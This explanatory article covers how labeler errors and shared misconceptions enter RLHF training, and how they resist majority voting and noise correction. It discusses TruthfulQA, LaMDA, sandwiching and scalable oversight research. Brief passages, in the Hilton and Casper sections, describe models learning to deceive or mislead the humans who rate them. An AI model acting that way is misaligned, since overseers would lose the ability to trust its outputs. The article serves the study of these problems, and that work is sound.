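# Scalable improvements in human feedback and one-off fixes for labeler errors

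## How human labels train models, and how a misconception gets marked true

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing, and it picks up the errors in that writing. Developers then have people, called labelers (or raters or annotators in some papers), judge the model's answers, and use those judgments to adjust the model. Many labelers are crowdworkers, whom companies recruit from a general online workforce without requiring any knowledge of the subject.

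Some labeler errors are popular misconceptions, and a developer can remove many of these by hiring better-informed people. This is a one-off fix if it stops helping when even the best-informed labelers can't see the error. A scalable improvement would keep labels accurate as models come to know more than the people judging them. Researchers look for such improvements in scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise models that outperform their supervisors.

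### From one judgment to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether an antibiotic will cure a cold, and the model drafts two answers. One is a fluent, friendly yes, with a reminder to finish the whole course. The other is a no, explaining that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. A labeler reads both and picks the yes.

A preference label records that choice. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a triplet of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The triplet doesn't include the labeler's reason, so a labeler who liked the warm tone and a labeler who believes antibiotics work for colds leave the same record. A truthfulness label is a more direct record, in which a labeler marks a statement true or false.

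In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Labelers rank possible outputs. If several labelers judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model itself.

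The reward model generalizes the labeler's mistake. It is usually trained to predict the labeler's choice from the gap between two answers' scores. If d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the predicted probability of the choice is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices more probable, which here raises the antibiotic answer's score and lowers the correct answer's. One label moves the scores very little. But if many labelers make similar choices about colds, flu and sore throats, the reward model will give high scores to confident antibiotic recommendations that no labeler has read.

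In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can all happen without review by anyone with medical knowledge, and the next user who asks about a cold is a little more likely to be told yes. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels, including any wrong ones.

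### Four causes of a "wrong" label

The labeler may have picked the yes through inattention. Such a labeler knows that antibiotics do nothing for a cold but skimmed the answers or clicked the wrong button, and would probably choose differently tomorrow. The cause may also have been lack of knowledge. A labeler with no view on antibiotics can judge only the writing, and the yes read better. Or the labeler may hold a misconception, a false belief that many people share and would affirm even after careful thought. Someone who took antibiotics for a cold and then recovered, as people with colds do, has what feels like evidence. Asking this labeler to concentrate doesn't help, because they have already read both answers closely and are confident that the correct one is wrong.

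A difference of opinion can look the same in the data as a mistake. Suppose both answers had said that antibiotics don't cure colds, one briskly and one gently, and two labelers had disagreed over which was better. Neither labeler would be wrong. Coyne explains why by distinguishing three roles that labelers play. Sometimes they supply evidence about a fact, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, so their knowledge matters and they can be wrong. At other times they exercise a kind of authority, helping to decide on the public's behalf how a system should behave, and there is no independent answer for them to miss. Deciding how gently to break the news is much closer to this second role. In the third role, labelers stand in for the designers and err when they depart from what the designers would have said.

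The distinction affects how a developer should check labels. Coyne points out that agreement among labelers is a sensible test of quality when they are reporting on a fact, but not when they represent a range of views. Even for facts, a widespread misconception makes the test unreliable, because labelers who share it can agree on the wrong label.

Real datasets seldom record why a label is wrong. Yeh and colleagues tried to find the causes of errors in the preference labels that Anthropic released in 2022, comparing each label with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. None of the eight matched the label in 7.11% of cases, and only one to three did in another 18.66%. The researchers then drew 160 comparisons and asked three new annotators to judge each one and explain their reasoning. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators contradicted the original label, the researchers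 attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabeling. In one such case, a user praised board games as a date idea and asked what else to try, and the original labeler preferred a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Where the new annotators could not agree, the researchers attributed 28% of cases to highly subjective questions and most of the rest to differing criteria or thresholds.

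The board-games label looks like inattention, but "mislabeling" in this study also covers ignorance and misconception, so we can't tell how much of the 64% comes from each. The method is also poorly suited to finding misconceptions, because reward models are themselves trained on preference data. If the same false belief is common in that data, the eight models will agree with the mistaken label and the method will treat it as reliable.

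### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is largely why misconceptions became a standard concern in the field. It tests models on 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a false belief. The paper focuses first on the text models learn from, because a model that is good at predicting human writing will also be good at predicting human errors. It calls false statements that are likely given the training text "imitative falsehoods". Labelers come from much the same population as the writers of that text, so an error common enough to reach a model through training text may well reach it again through feedback.

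The researchers chose the questions to be hard for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They wrote candidates, tried them on the model, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. Scores therefore measure how well a model handles deliberately difficult questions, not how often it errs in ordinary use. The Misconceptions category has 100 questions, and others deal with health, law, conspiracies and superstition. The health questions include whether coughing can stop a heart attack (it cannot) and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (nothing in particular). Answers must be literally true, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so the researchers scored informativeness separately.

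The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family of open models, the smallest gave true answers to 43.6% of questions and the largest to 26.8%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

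That pattern no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models are now often the most truthful, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) was probably close to human level, though the 2021 paper gives no human score for the new multiple-choice format. It attributes part of the change to later training that targets truthfulness, including RLHF. Human feedback can evidently push a model away from popular errors when someone involved in the labeling knows the right answer.

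The 2021 paper reports a human score of 94% for answers written out in full, based on one person. Lin and colleagues recruited an outside researcher, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. That score is a fair estimate of how an educated person with a search engine would do, but it is weak evidence of what a crowdworker working from memory would mark as true.

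The answer key also contains errors. A second outside researcher, choosing between one true and one false answer on 100 questions, disagreed with the key on 7%, though Lin and colleagues attributed about half of those disagreements to haste. They revised 43 questions to make them less ambiguous and estimated that, even without counting this improvement, people who had read the instructions would dispute 2–6% of the evaluations. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a newer test of factual errors, also mentions wrong or outdated reference answers in the benchmark. In a discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a critic called many of the items badly labeled. One of the benchmark's authors admitted to mistakes but replied that the critic had produced a single debatable example. The critic also found that about 60% of the sources were Wikipedia, which seemed acceptable for a question about earthworms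 but less so for one about politics.

TruthfulQA's format has caused more trouble than its factual errors. In the original multiple-choice version, many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They doubted that models had exploited the flaw much, since nearly all models scored higher on the new version. According to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering model behavior, the revision also fixed typos and removed outdated questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two-option file has 790 questions because 27 of the original 817 had no suitable false answer to pair.

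Namjoo and colleagues found that the new version leaks as well. A basic classifier that looks at six surface features of an answer, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the question. Most of that accuracy comes from negation. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. Questions about misconceptions naturally produce this pattern because the right reply is so often "no", but a model that tends to deny claims in general gets credit for knowledge it may not have. The researchers released a subset of 476 pairs on which the classifier's accuracy falls to 52.2%. Models rank in nearly the same order on the subset as on the full set, so the leak casts more doubt on absolute scores than on comparisons between models.

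### When shared belief counts as knowledge

Lin and colleagues could attach a source to every question because they had only 817. A developer labeling tens of thousands of chatbot replies has to decide which claims are worth looking up. Google published its rule for deciding this for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, wanted the model to support its factual claims with known sources. They collected 4,000 conversations between crowdworkers and the model, and asked crowdworkers whether each of the model's turns made a claim about the outside world and whether they knew the claim to be true. If three crowdworkers all said they did, the team treated the claim as common knowledge and did not require a check against a source. For claims that did need checking, crowdworkers wrote down the searches they would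 run and edited the reply to fit the results. Crowdworkers who corrected conversations for the model to imitate also did not have to research claims that did not go beyond simple common sense. LaMDA was trained to predict the ratings and imitate the corrections, without the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, but its labels were the same kind of human judgment.

The exemption seems reasonable, since nobody needs a citation for the claim that horses have four legs, the paper's own example of a well-known fact. The procedure also handles ignorance well, because a labeler who doesn't know whether a claim is true says so, and a search follows. The trained model also searched when it met obscure claims. When a draft reply said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, the model ran searches, found no support and dropped the claim.

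The same rule can let through a misconception such as "antibiotics cure colds", because people who believe it feel that they know it. If seven in ten labelers believed the claim, three chosen at random would all vouch for it about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and it would skip the search that would have exposed it. Inattention is a much smaller risk, since three labelers who each slip independently one time in twenty would all slip on the same claim once in 8,000. The rule thus directs checking towards claims that labelers doubt and away from those they are sure of, including their misconceptions. Thoppilan and colleagues don't report how many false claims passed this way, so the size of the problem in LaMDA is unknown.

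Other procedures don't depend on the labeler's own beliefs. In DeepMind's *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), labelers who judged answers to TruthfulQA questions were given trusted correct and incorrect answers and told to rely on them. A labeler who believed that antibiotics work on colds could still have judged an answer about them correctly. The method requires someone to have written trustworthy answers beforehand.

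Hiring better-educated labelers would also correct the label. If one of LaMDA's three crowdworkers had been a pharmacist, the antibiotic claim would have been checked with a search. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton (2022), a co-author of TruthfulQA, expected that training on human judgments would probably make models much more truthful in the short term. But Hilton did not expect simple human supervision to be enough for far more capable systems, and already saw signs of its limits in WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. A pharmacist can correct the label because pharmacists already know about colds and antibiotics, so this fix may teach researchers little about supervising a model that knows more than its labelers. Researchers can imitate that harder situation with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than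 they do and experts only check the result.

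## What makes an improvement in feedback scalable

The argument that better-informed labelers won't be enough has three premises. Labels are useful only where labelers can tell the better answer from the worse one. Models will come to know more than any labeler about the subject. A developer who improves labels by choosing people who know more can't go beyond the best people available. If all three are true, choosing better-informed labelers can improve labels only up to a limit, and models will eventually pass it.

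Suppose crowdworkers pick the more accurate of two medical answers 60% of the time, and doctors 85%. Hiring doctors is then a large improvement. But if a later model writes pairs of answers that differ only on points no doctor can check, both groups will be right about half the time, and the money spent on doctors doesn't improve accuracy. If the less accurate answer is also more persuasive, both groups may do worse than chance.

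People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Someone with no idea how to make a room-temperature superconductor can still measure whether a sample conducts without resistance. A model can therefore become better than its labelers at producing answers well before they become unable to check them. This probably raises the limit on what models can learn from human feedback by a lot in mathematics and physics, and by less in medicine or public policy, where bad advice can look good for years.

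The premise about models is a prediction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on why AI may be difficult to steer, puts this prediction at the center of "outer alignment", the problem of making the training signal reward the behavior developers want. The essay describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than you are, and describes less capable systems as much easier to oversee. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Esposito, Zhang and Ansari (2026) argued in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that human judgment good enough for building tests of leading models is structurally scarce. Their subject is benchmarks, but training labels also depend on people who can tell when a leading model is wrong.

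TruthfulQA co-author Jacob Hilton argues that it is especially worrying when labelers make errors because a question is too hard for them, since these errors reward a model for deceiving the people who judge it and get worse as the model becomes more capable. Mistakes that labelers make because they are tired do not systematically reward deception or get worse with the model's capability.

The terms "one-off fix" and "scalable improvement" therefore describe changes to the feedback process, and either kind of change can remove the same error. A pharmacist would correct the label on the antibiotic question, and so would a procedure that led labelers who believe the myth to discover their own mistake. The procedure might also work on a question that no pharmacist could answer.

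### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to look for such procedures before models become more capable than all humans. GPT-3's training data included a great deal of text about illness, and the model could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on a web forum. But by default it continued a prompt much as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had.

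The proposal was to "sandwich" a model between people who are less capable than it is at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group tries to train the model as well as the more capable group would have. For example, people who can't code might train a model to write short programs, or people who barely know French might train one to translate it. Cotra suggested several ways to help the less capable group, including models that explain technical terms, ways to split a problem among many people, and better training for labelers.

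John Wentworth, a researcher who commented on the proposal, thought many readers would miss the condition that made it interesting: the experts and any data from them must be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Cotra agreed, and added that the proposal should have emphasized this more.

The condition rules out hiring better labelers. If a team of non-coders gets stuck and asks a programmer to label the hard cases, the model will probably improve, but the team will have learned only that programmers can supervise a model that writes simple programs, which everyone knew. The same fix won't work once no programmer can judge the code. Cotra also pointed out that refusing to use the best people for the job separates this research from ordinary product development, where a company would hire them. Better training for labelers is still allowed, as long as it doesn't teach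 them what the experts know.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a more detailed experimental design. They define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Their non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In the medical case, they could not ask a clinician or open a medical journal, although the model may have learned from thousands of journal articles. This difference in access is meant to imitate a future in which the model has knowledge that its supervisors cannot check directly.

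The design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then examine the result and compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process until they can say whether techniques of that type are good enough, how often they fail and how harmful the failures would be. The goal is a technique that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without correction from experts, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, because only the inner loop will be possible once a model surpasses every expert.

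Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, in which participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered difficult exam questions, and one scored 84% without help, against 57% for the other four. The researchers excluded the high scorer from the results, because someone who outperforms the model unaided can't show how to supervise a model that knows more. A company hiring labelers would have kept that person for their accuracy.

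In the simplified experiment, people working with the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores. That is encouraging, but it does not settle how hard the full problem is. Wentworth had put an 80% chance on nobody being able to solve sandwiching in a general way without major conceptual progress. Wentworth expected that a business owner working with a lawyer would usually get a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law, and had seen product designers who couldn't code do worse than one who could. Cotra replied that too few people had tried the problem to tell whether it was easy or very hard, and neither of them offered measurements.

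### The dispute over WebGPT's labelers

Real labeling projects often mix the two kinds of improvement. Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, later argued about its labelers with Oliver Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka had said that RLHF in practice meant workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, thinking about each item for a few seconds.

Hilton called this mostly wrong. WebGPT's contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a 17-page instruction manual and had to pass a trial that the researchers checked by hand. They spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison, using citations that the model supplied.

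Habryka admitted that "seconds" was wrong and that the difference mattered, but did not accept that these were a different kind of labeler. Habryka replied that most Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees and that employers often give them long manuals. In Habryka's experience running surveys, contractors from the freelancing site Upwork did no better.

Hilton estimated that about a third of the effort on WebGPT went into moving from quick Mechanical Turk judgments to the data collection the project actually used, or about two thirds counting the model's citations. On these figures, choosing, training and checking people took roughly as much effort as having the model assist them. Hilton regarded model assistance as the main hope for feedback that keeps pace with models. The contractors' degrees and the manual improved the labels, but they don't provide a way to judge an answer that is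 beyond every contractor. Citations might help with that, if a labeler can check a source without already knowing the subject.

Habryka was less hopeful, and said there were strong arguments that most approaches that scale well over a short range do not do so over a long one. By the end they disagreed more about how much any improvement in labeling changes the underlying problem than about who the labelers were.

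### Tractable and fundamental problems

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the problems of RLHF in a similar way. It calls a problem tractable if developers could address it by doing RLHF better, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

The survey classes "common misconceptions" as tractable, among the simple mistakes people make because of limited time, attention or care. It classes the inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental, because human intelligence is limited and people can't be expected to properly evaluate superhuman work on complex tasks. The survey cites a 2022 study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Another fundamental problem, according to the survey,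 is that models can learn to mislead the people who judge them.

A lack of "time, attention or care" doesn't explain misconceptions well. The survey's remedies for simple mistakes are better working conditions and quality assurance, but a well-rested labeler who believes that antibiotics cure colds will still mark the wrong answer. Choosing and training labelers better, which is the survey's remedy for harmful biases, suits misconceptions more closely. Either way, the problem is tractable, at least while someone who knows the truth is available.

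Casper and colleagues call their distinction "soft" and describe several of their own classifications as marginal. It also differs somewhat from the distinction between one-off fixes and scalable improvements, because it depends on whether a remedy still counts as RLHF rather than on how long the remedy will keep working. Hilton treats AI assistance for labelers as part of RLHF research, so a scalable improvement could conceivably come from inside RLHF.

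### Objections

One objection is that the two kinds of improvement differ only in degree. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people think too much about actions so subtle that no human could ever understand them. More often, according to the essay, an AI will take many actions, any one of which a person could eventually understand, but nobody will have time to study them all. If a model rewrites part of a company's software, an engineer might find a hidden security flaw after a week of study, but the company can't spend a week on every change. A good oversight technique would then get more accuracy out of each hour of human work. This view also fits an older definition used by Casper and colleagues, which describes scalable oversight as supervising models effectively with limited resources.

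On this account, specialists could remain useful for longer than the ceiling argument suggests. With 10,000 hours of specialist time, a developer who needs 100,000 labels can spend six minutes on each, while one who needs only 1,000 can spend ten hours. The essay says larger models may learn from fewer labels, which would make a small number of expensive labels the best choice. But it accepts that checking some subtle actions would cost more than the project's entire budget. So the objection mostly implies that accurate labels would become gradually more expensive rather than suddenly unobtainable. Hiring specialists improves accuracy for a while, and a scalable improvement would slow that rise in cost.

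Another objection is that one-off fixes protect people now. Someone who asks whether to take antibiotics needs a correct answer today, and a pharmacist's label can help provide it. This is a good reason to pay for the pharmacist, and it is consistent with the ceiling argument. But better labels cost more, which leaves less of a limited budget for longer-term research.

Some people doubt that the longer-term work is desirable. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* asks whether it is closer to capabilities research than to safety research. Researchers often justify the work with the example of an AI chief executive, which the author thinks nobody should try to build. One-off fixes might be enough, but only as long as every developer limited AI to tasks that people can judge.

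Hilton proposed treating outer alignment as a problem of data quality. On this view, outer alignment is solved if the training data correctly favors good behavior over bad, and errors that favor bad behavior are a problem whatever their cause. Ordinary errors could therefore be catastrophic too. A perfect method for supervising superhuman models would be of little use if people carried it out carelessly. Hilton thought the right precautions depended on how much data developers would need. With a large amount, they would have to delegate the work to many people and check it, while with a small amount they could examine every item closely.

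One commenter replied that the right cosmic rays hitting a processor would also produce an aligned model, but that this doesn't make outer alignment a cosmic ray problem, and it is no more a data problem. A real solution has to work with data that people can obtain. Hilton answered that for a general method such as reinforcement learning, outer alignment just means having good enough data, and that any solution on paper still needs people to implement it properly. Another commenter pointed out that both good and bad models can fit the same data. Hilton accepted this, but had meant the claim to cover only outer alignment. Casper and colleagues similarly list reward models that learn the wrong thing from correct labels as one of the fundamental problems.

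This dispute depends largely on what "quality" includes. Scalable oversight is one way of improving data quality if quality includes labels that no unaided person could give. But the ceiling remains if quality only means fewer mistakes by the kind of people who label now. Researchers who work on data often seem to use the narrower meaning. Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in a survey of the field, describes an effort to get a clearer signal from annotators and reduce noise and bias. It estimates that 20 to 50 full-time researchers work on this and treats scalable oversight as a separate area. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, argue that the field has concentrated on algorithms and often underestimates the role of data. They could be right even if reducing labelers' mistakes eventually stops helping.

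### Four tests for a claimed gain

Anyone who reports better labels can ask four questions about the improvement.

1. Does it survive comparison with a better-informed pool? A change that helps crowdworkers may only give them something that specialists already know. Researchers can check by giving the same help to specialists, on questions hard enough that they too make mistakes.
2. Does it work without experts? People who know the subject should supply no labels, answers or reference material, and should appear only at the end to check the results.
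3. Does it carry over to new subjects? Cotra asked for procedures that don't depend on the researchers' own understanding of one field.
4. Does it hold as the model gets stronger? Cotra wanted researchers to show that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger.

Passing all four tests would not prove that an improvement will last, because someone has to know the right answers to score them. Cotra was optimistic because, if similar tools helped people at several levels of ability in several subjects, there would be no particular reason for them to fail at a level just above the best humans. For models in that range, Cotra suggested giving ordinary people and experts the same assistance and checking whether the models they train behave alike. If they do, the result no longer depends on how much the labelers know. Habryka's warning about short and long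 ranges still applies to much more capable models.

A developer could give labelers a list of known myths with the correct answers. This would fix the antibiotic label immediately, but a pharmacist would learn nothing from that entry, and somebody who already knew the facts would have to write it. Each new subject also needs a new list, since a list of medical myths doesn't help with tax law. The entries stay correct as models improve, but stronger models will increasingly make mistakes that nobody has thought to write down. Although the list fails every test, it may still be the easiest way to remove the errors it covers.

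Degree requirements are harder to classify. If the developer requires degrees in the subject, the gain comes from expertise, which the sandwiching rules exclude. That gain will also shrink when the comparison group has more advanced training, and it will disappear once the model's answers are beyond everyone in that group. Requiring a degree in any subject, which WebGPT's contractors typically had, might have a more lasting effect. If education makes people more likely to check a source or notice the limits of their own knowledge, those habits could carry over to subjects they never studied. A developer would have to test graduates outside their own fields to show this. Even then, the habits would stop helping when there is no source the labeler can understand.

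AI-written critiques have a better chance of scaling. A model lists the flaws it finds in an answer, and the labeler reads the list before judging. In one version that Bowman and colleagues describe, people also train the critic with human feedback, so that each model helps them supervise the other. A critique could point out an error that a specialist had overlooked, and the same procedure can apply to medicine, law or code. Whether it works without experts depends on how the developer trains the critic. If doctors wrote the example critiques, the method still relies on their knowledge and may stop working where that knowledge ends.

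A more capable model can write better critiques, but it can also make errors that are harder to find, and the critiques may not improve fast enough to catch them. The critic may also share a labeler's mistake. If its training labels came from people who believe that antibiotics cure colds, it could learn to criticize the correct answer, giving a labeler with the same misconception another reason to choose the wrong one.

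## Random errors, shared errors and what majority votes can fix

A common way to improve labels is to ask several people the same question and keep the majority answer. This works well when labelers make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose each of five labelers has a 20% chance of marking a statement wrongly. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

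The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five labelers are wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 5.8%.

Now suppose the statement is a misconception, and each labeler has a 60% chance of believing it. By the same calculation, the majority vote is wrong 68.3% of the time, so the developer has paid for four extra labels and made the result worse. This can happen even if no labeler copies another, as long as they come from a population in which most people hold the belief.

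The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a very large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that this requires voters to be right more than half the time and their errors to be independent. A common misconception violates the first condition when it makes voters wrong more often than right.

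### Two pools with the same average accuracy

A developer usually knows, at best, how accurate labelers are on average. Two pools of labelers could both average 80% accuracy but make different kinds of errors. In the first pool, every item has a 20% error rate. In the second, the error rate is 60% on the quarter of items that involve a misconception and 6.7% on the rest, which also averages 20%.

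| Labelers per item | Majority accuracy, every item at 20% error | Majority accuracy, a quarter of items misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 78.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% |

In the pool with misconceptions, voting soon removes nearly all the errors on ordinary items. After that, extra labelers mostly make the majority more likely to choose the misconception. Accuracy is highest with three labelers, and it is lower with 25 than with one.

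The 75% limit matches a general result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The majority vote of a very large group is right about as often as the circumstances lead individual voters towards the truth, which here is on three quarters of the items. According to the entry, larger groups still do better despite some misleading cases if accuracy any given distance above one half is at least as common as accuracy the same distance below it. That condition fails here because a quarter of the items have 40% accuracy and none have 60%.

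Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. They studied judgments such as toxicity and offensiveness, where they wanted to capture the range of human opinion. But on factual items like those in the table, going from five labelers to eleven would lower accuracy slightly.

### How much a vote is worth

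In the pool with misconceptions, one labeler's mistake makes it more likely that another will make the same mistake. A labeler is wrong 20% of the time on average, but if one labeler gets an item wrong, the chance that another does too is 47%. Across the pool, the correlation between two labelers' errors is one third.

Statisticians often convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation. Five labelers with a correlation of one third count as about 2.1 independent voters. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so no number of labelers from this pool would count as more than three.

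The effective number describes how much the share of votes varies but doesn't predict how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* also proves that correlation merely slows the gain from adding voters, as long as shared influences never push the voters' accuracy below 50%. In cases where they do, adding voters from the same pool can't correct the majority's error.

Researchers have measured shared errors in AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of human labelers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges, built from five small open models, on 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were individually far more accurate, at 91–93%, but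 their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Adding weaker models to the panel brought in different mistakes, but also more of them. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

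*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on legal questions. When several of its 15 models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These results are about models rather than people, but they show that a majority vote can be wrong even when some members of the group have the right answer.

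### Random flips in preference labels

Preference labels need slightly different treatment, because even a well-informed labeler won't always choose the same answer. Researchers usually describe this with the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier for reward models, in which the gap between two answers' quality scores determines the probability p that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied what happens when some of these labels flip at random. Let e stand for the chance of a flip. A label favors A either because the labeler preferred A and the label survived, or because the labeler preferred B and the label flipped. The observed preference for A is therefore

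(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 80% and e is 20%, the observed preference is 68%. The gap between the scores appears smaller than it is, but A still scores higher. Both are true for every pair as long as e is below one half. At one half, every observed preference is 50% and the labels carry no information. Above one half, the order reverses.

Random flips do increase the number of labels needed to train a model well. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error that is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To match the bound for clean labels, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels if 20% of them flip, and 25 times as many if 40% do. They also designed a training method that corrects for the flips, so that on average noisy labels give the same training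 signal as clean ones. The method requires an estimate of e, which they suggest finding by trial on held-out data.

A misconception breaks the assumption that e is the same for every pair. In the earlier example of whether antibiotics cure colds, if informed labelers would always prefer the correct answer but 60% of the actual labelers believe the myth, then e is 0.6 for this pair. Only 40% of labels favor the correct answer, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that 40% more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

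The average flip rate across the dataset may still be only 20%. If the developer corrects for that average, the estimated preference for the correct answer falls from 40% to (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 33%. The correction assumes that random noise has weakened a real preference for the myth, so it strengthens that preference.

More selective methods may have a related weakness. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves a label at full weight if it matches the ranking of the model being trained, and adjusts only the labels that don't match. That is sensible for scattered flips, but if a model has learned the myth from many consistent labels, its ranking will match the next label that favors the myth, and that label will keep its full weight.

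### Giving better labelers more weight

A simple majority counts every labeler equally. A developer who knew how accurate each labeler was could do better by weighting their votes. If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the best weight for a labeler with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)). A labeler who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% labeler outvotes five 60% labelers.

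Usually nobody knows these accuracies, because finding them would require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them anyway. Their example was medical records, in which a patient's true response may be unavailable. Applied to labels, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional truth.
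2. Compare each labeler with those answers and estimate how often that labeler marks true statements as false, and false ones as true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labelers with lower estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the comparison and the recalculation until the estimates settle.

The separate error rates for true and false statements can matter a great deal. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of twelve labelers, two of them hostile, who missed real members of a category more often than they wrongly added others. With three labels per item, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, and majority voting recovered 79.4%. In a version with no hostile labelers, Dawid–Skene led by only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

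People are more reliable on some subjects than on others. *The Expertise Problem* argues that in RLHF, how far to trust a piece of feedback depends on both the person and the part of the task. A single weight per person would give a pharmacist the same influence on tax law as on antibiotics. Items also differ in difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) tested the Dawid–Skene model on thousands of dental X-rays that five dentists had examined, and on a set of language judgments from Mechanical Turk. The model failed a check of whether it could reproduce the pattern of the real ratings, while versions that also estimated each item's difficulty passed.

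Shared misconceptions remain a problem for all these models. Suppose ten labelers make no random errors, but nine of them share misconceptions that make them wrong on a quarter of the items. The tenth, a pharmacist, gets everything right. The method starts from the majority answers, so it estimates that the nine are always right and the pharmacist is right only 75% of the time, when the reverse is true. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because the estimates already fit the labels perfectly. A model with item difficulty would also tend to class the items the nine get wrong as easy, since almost everyone gives the same answer.

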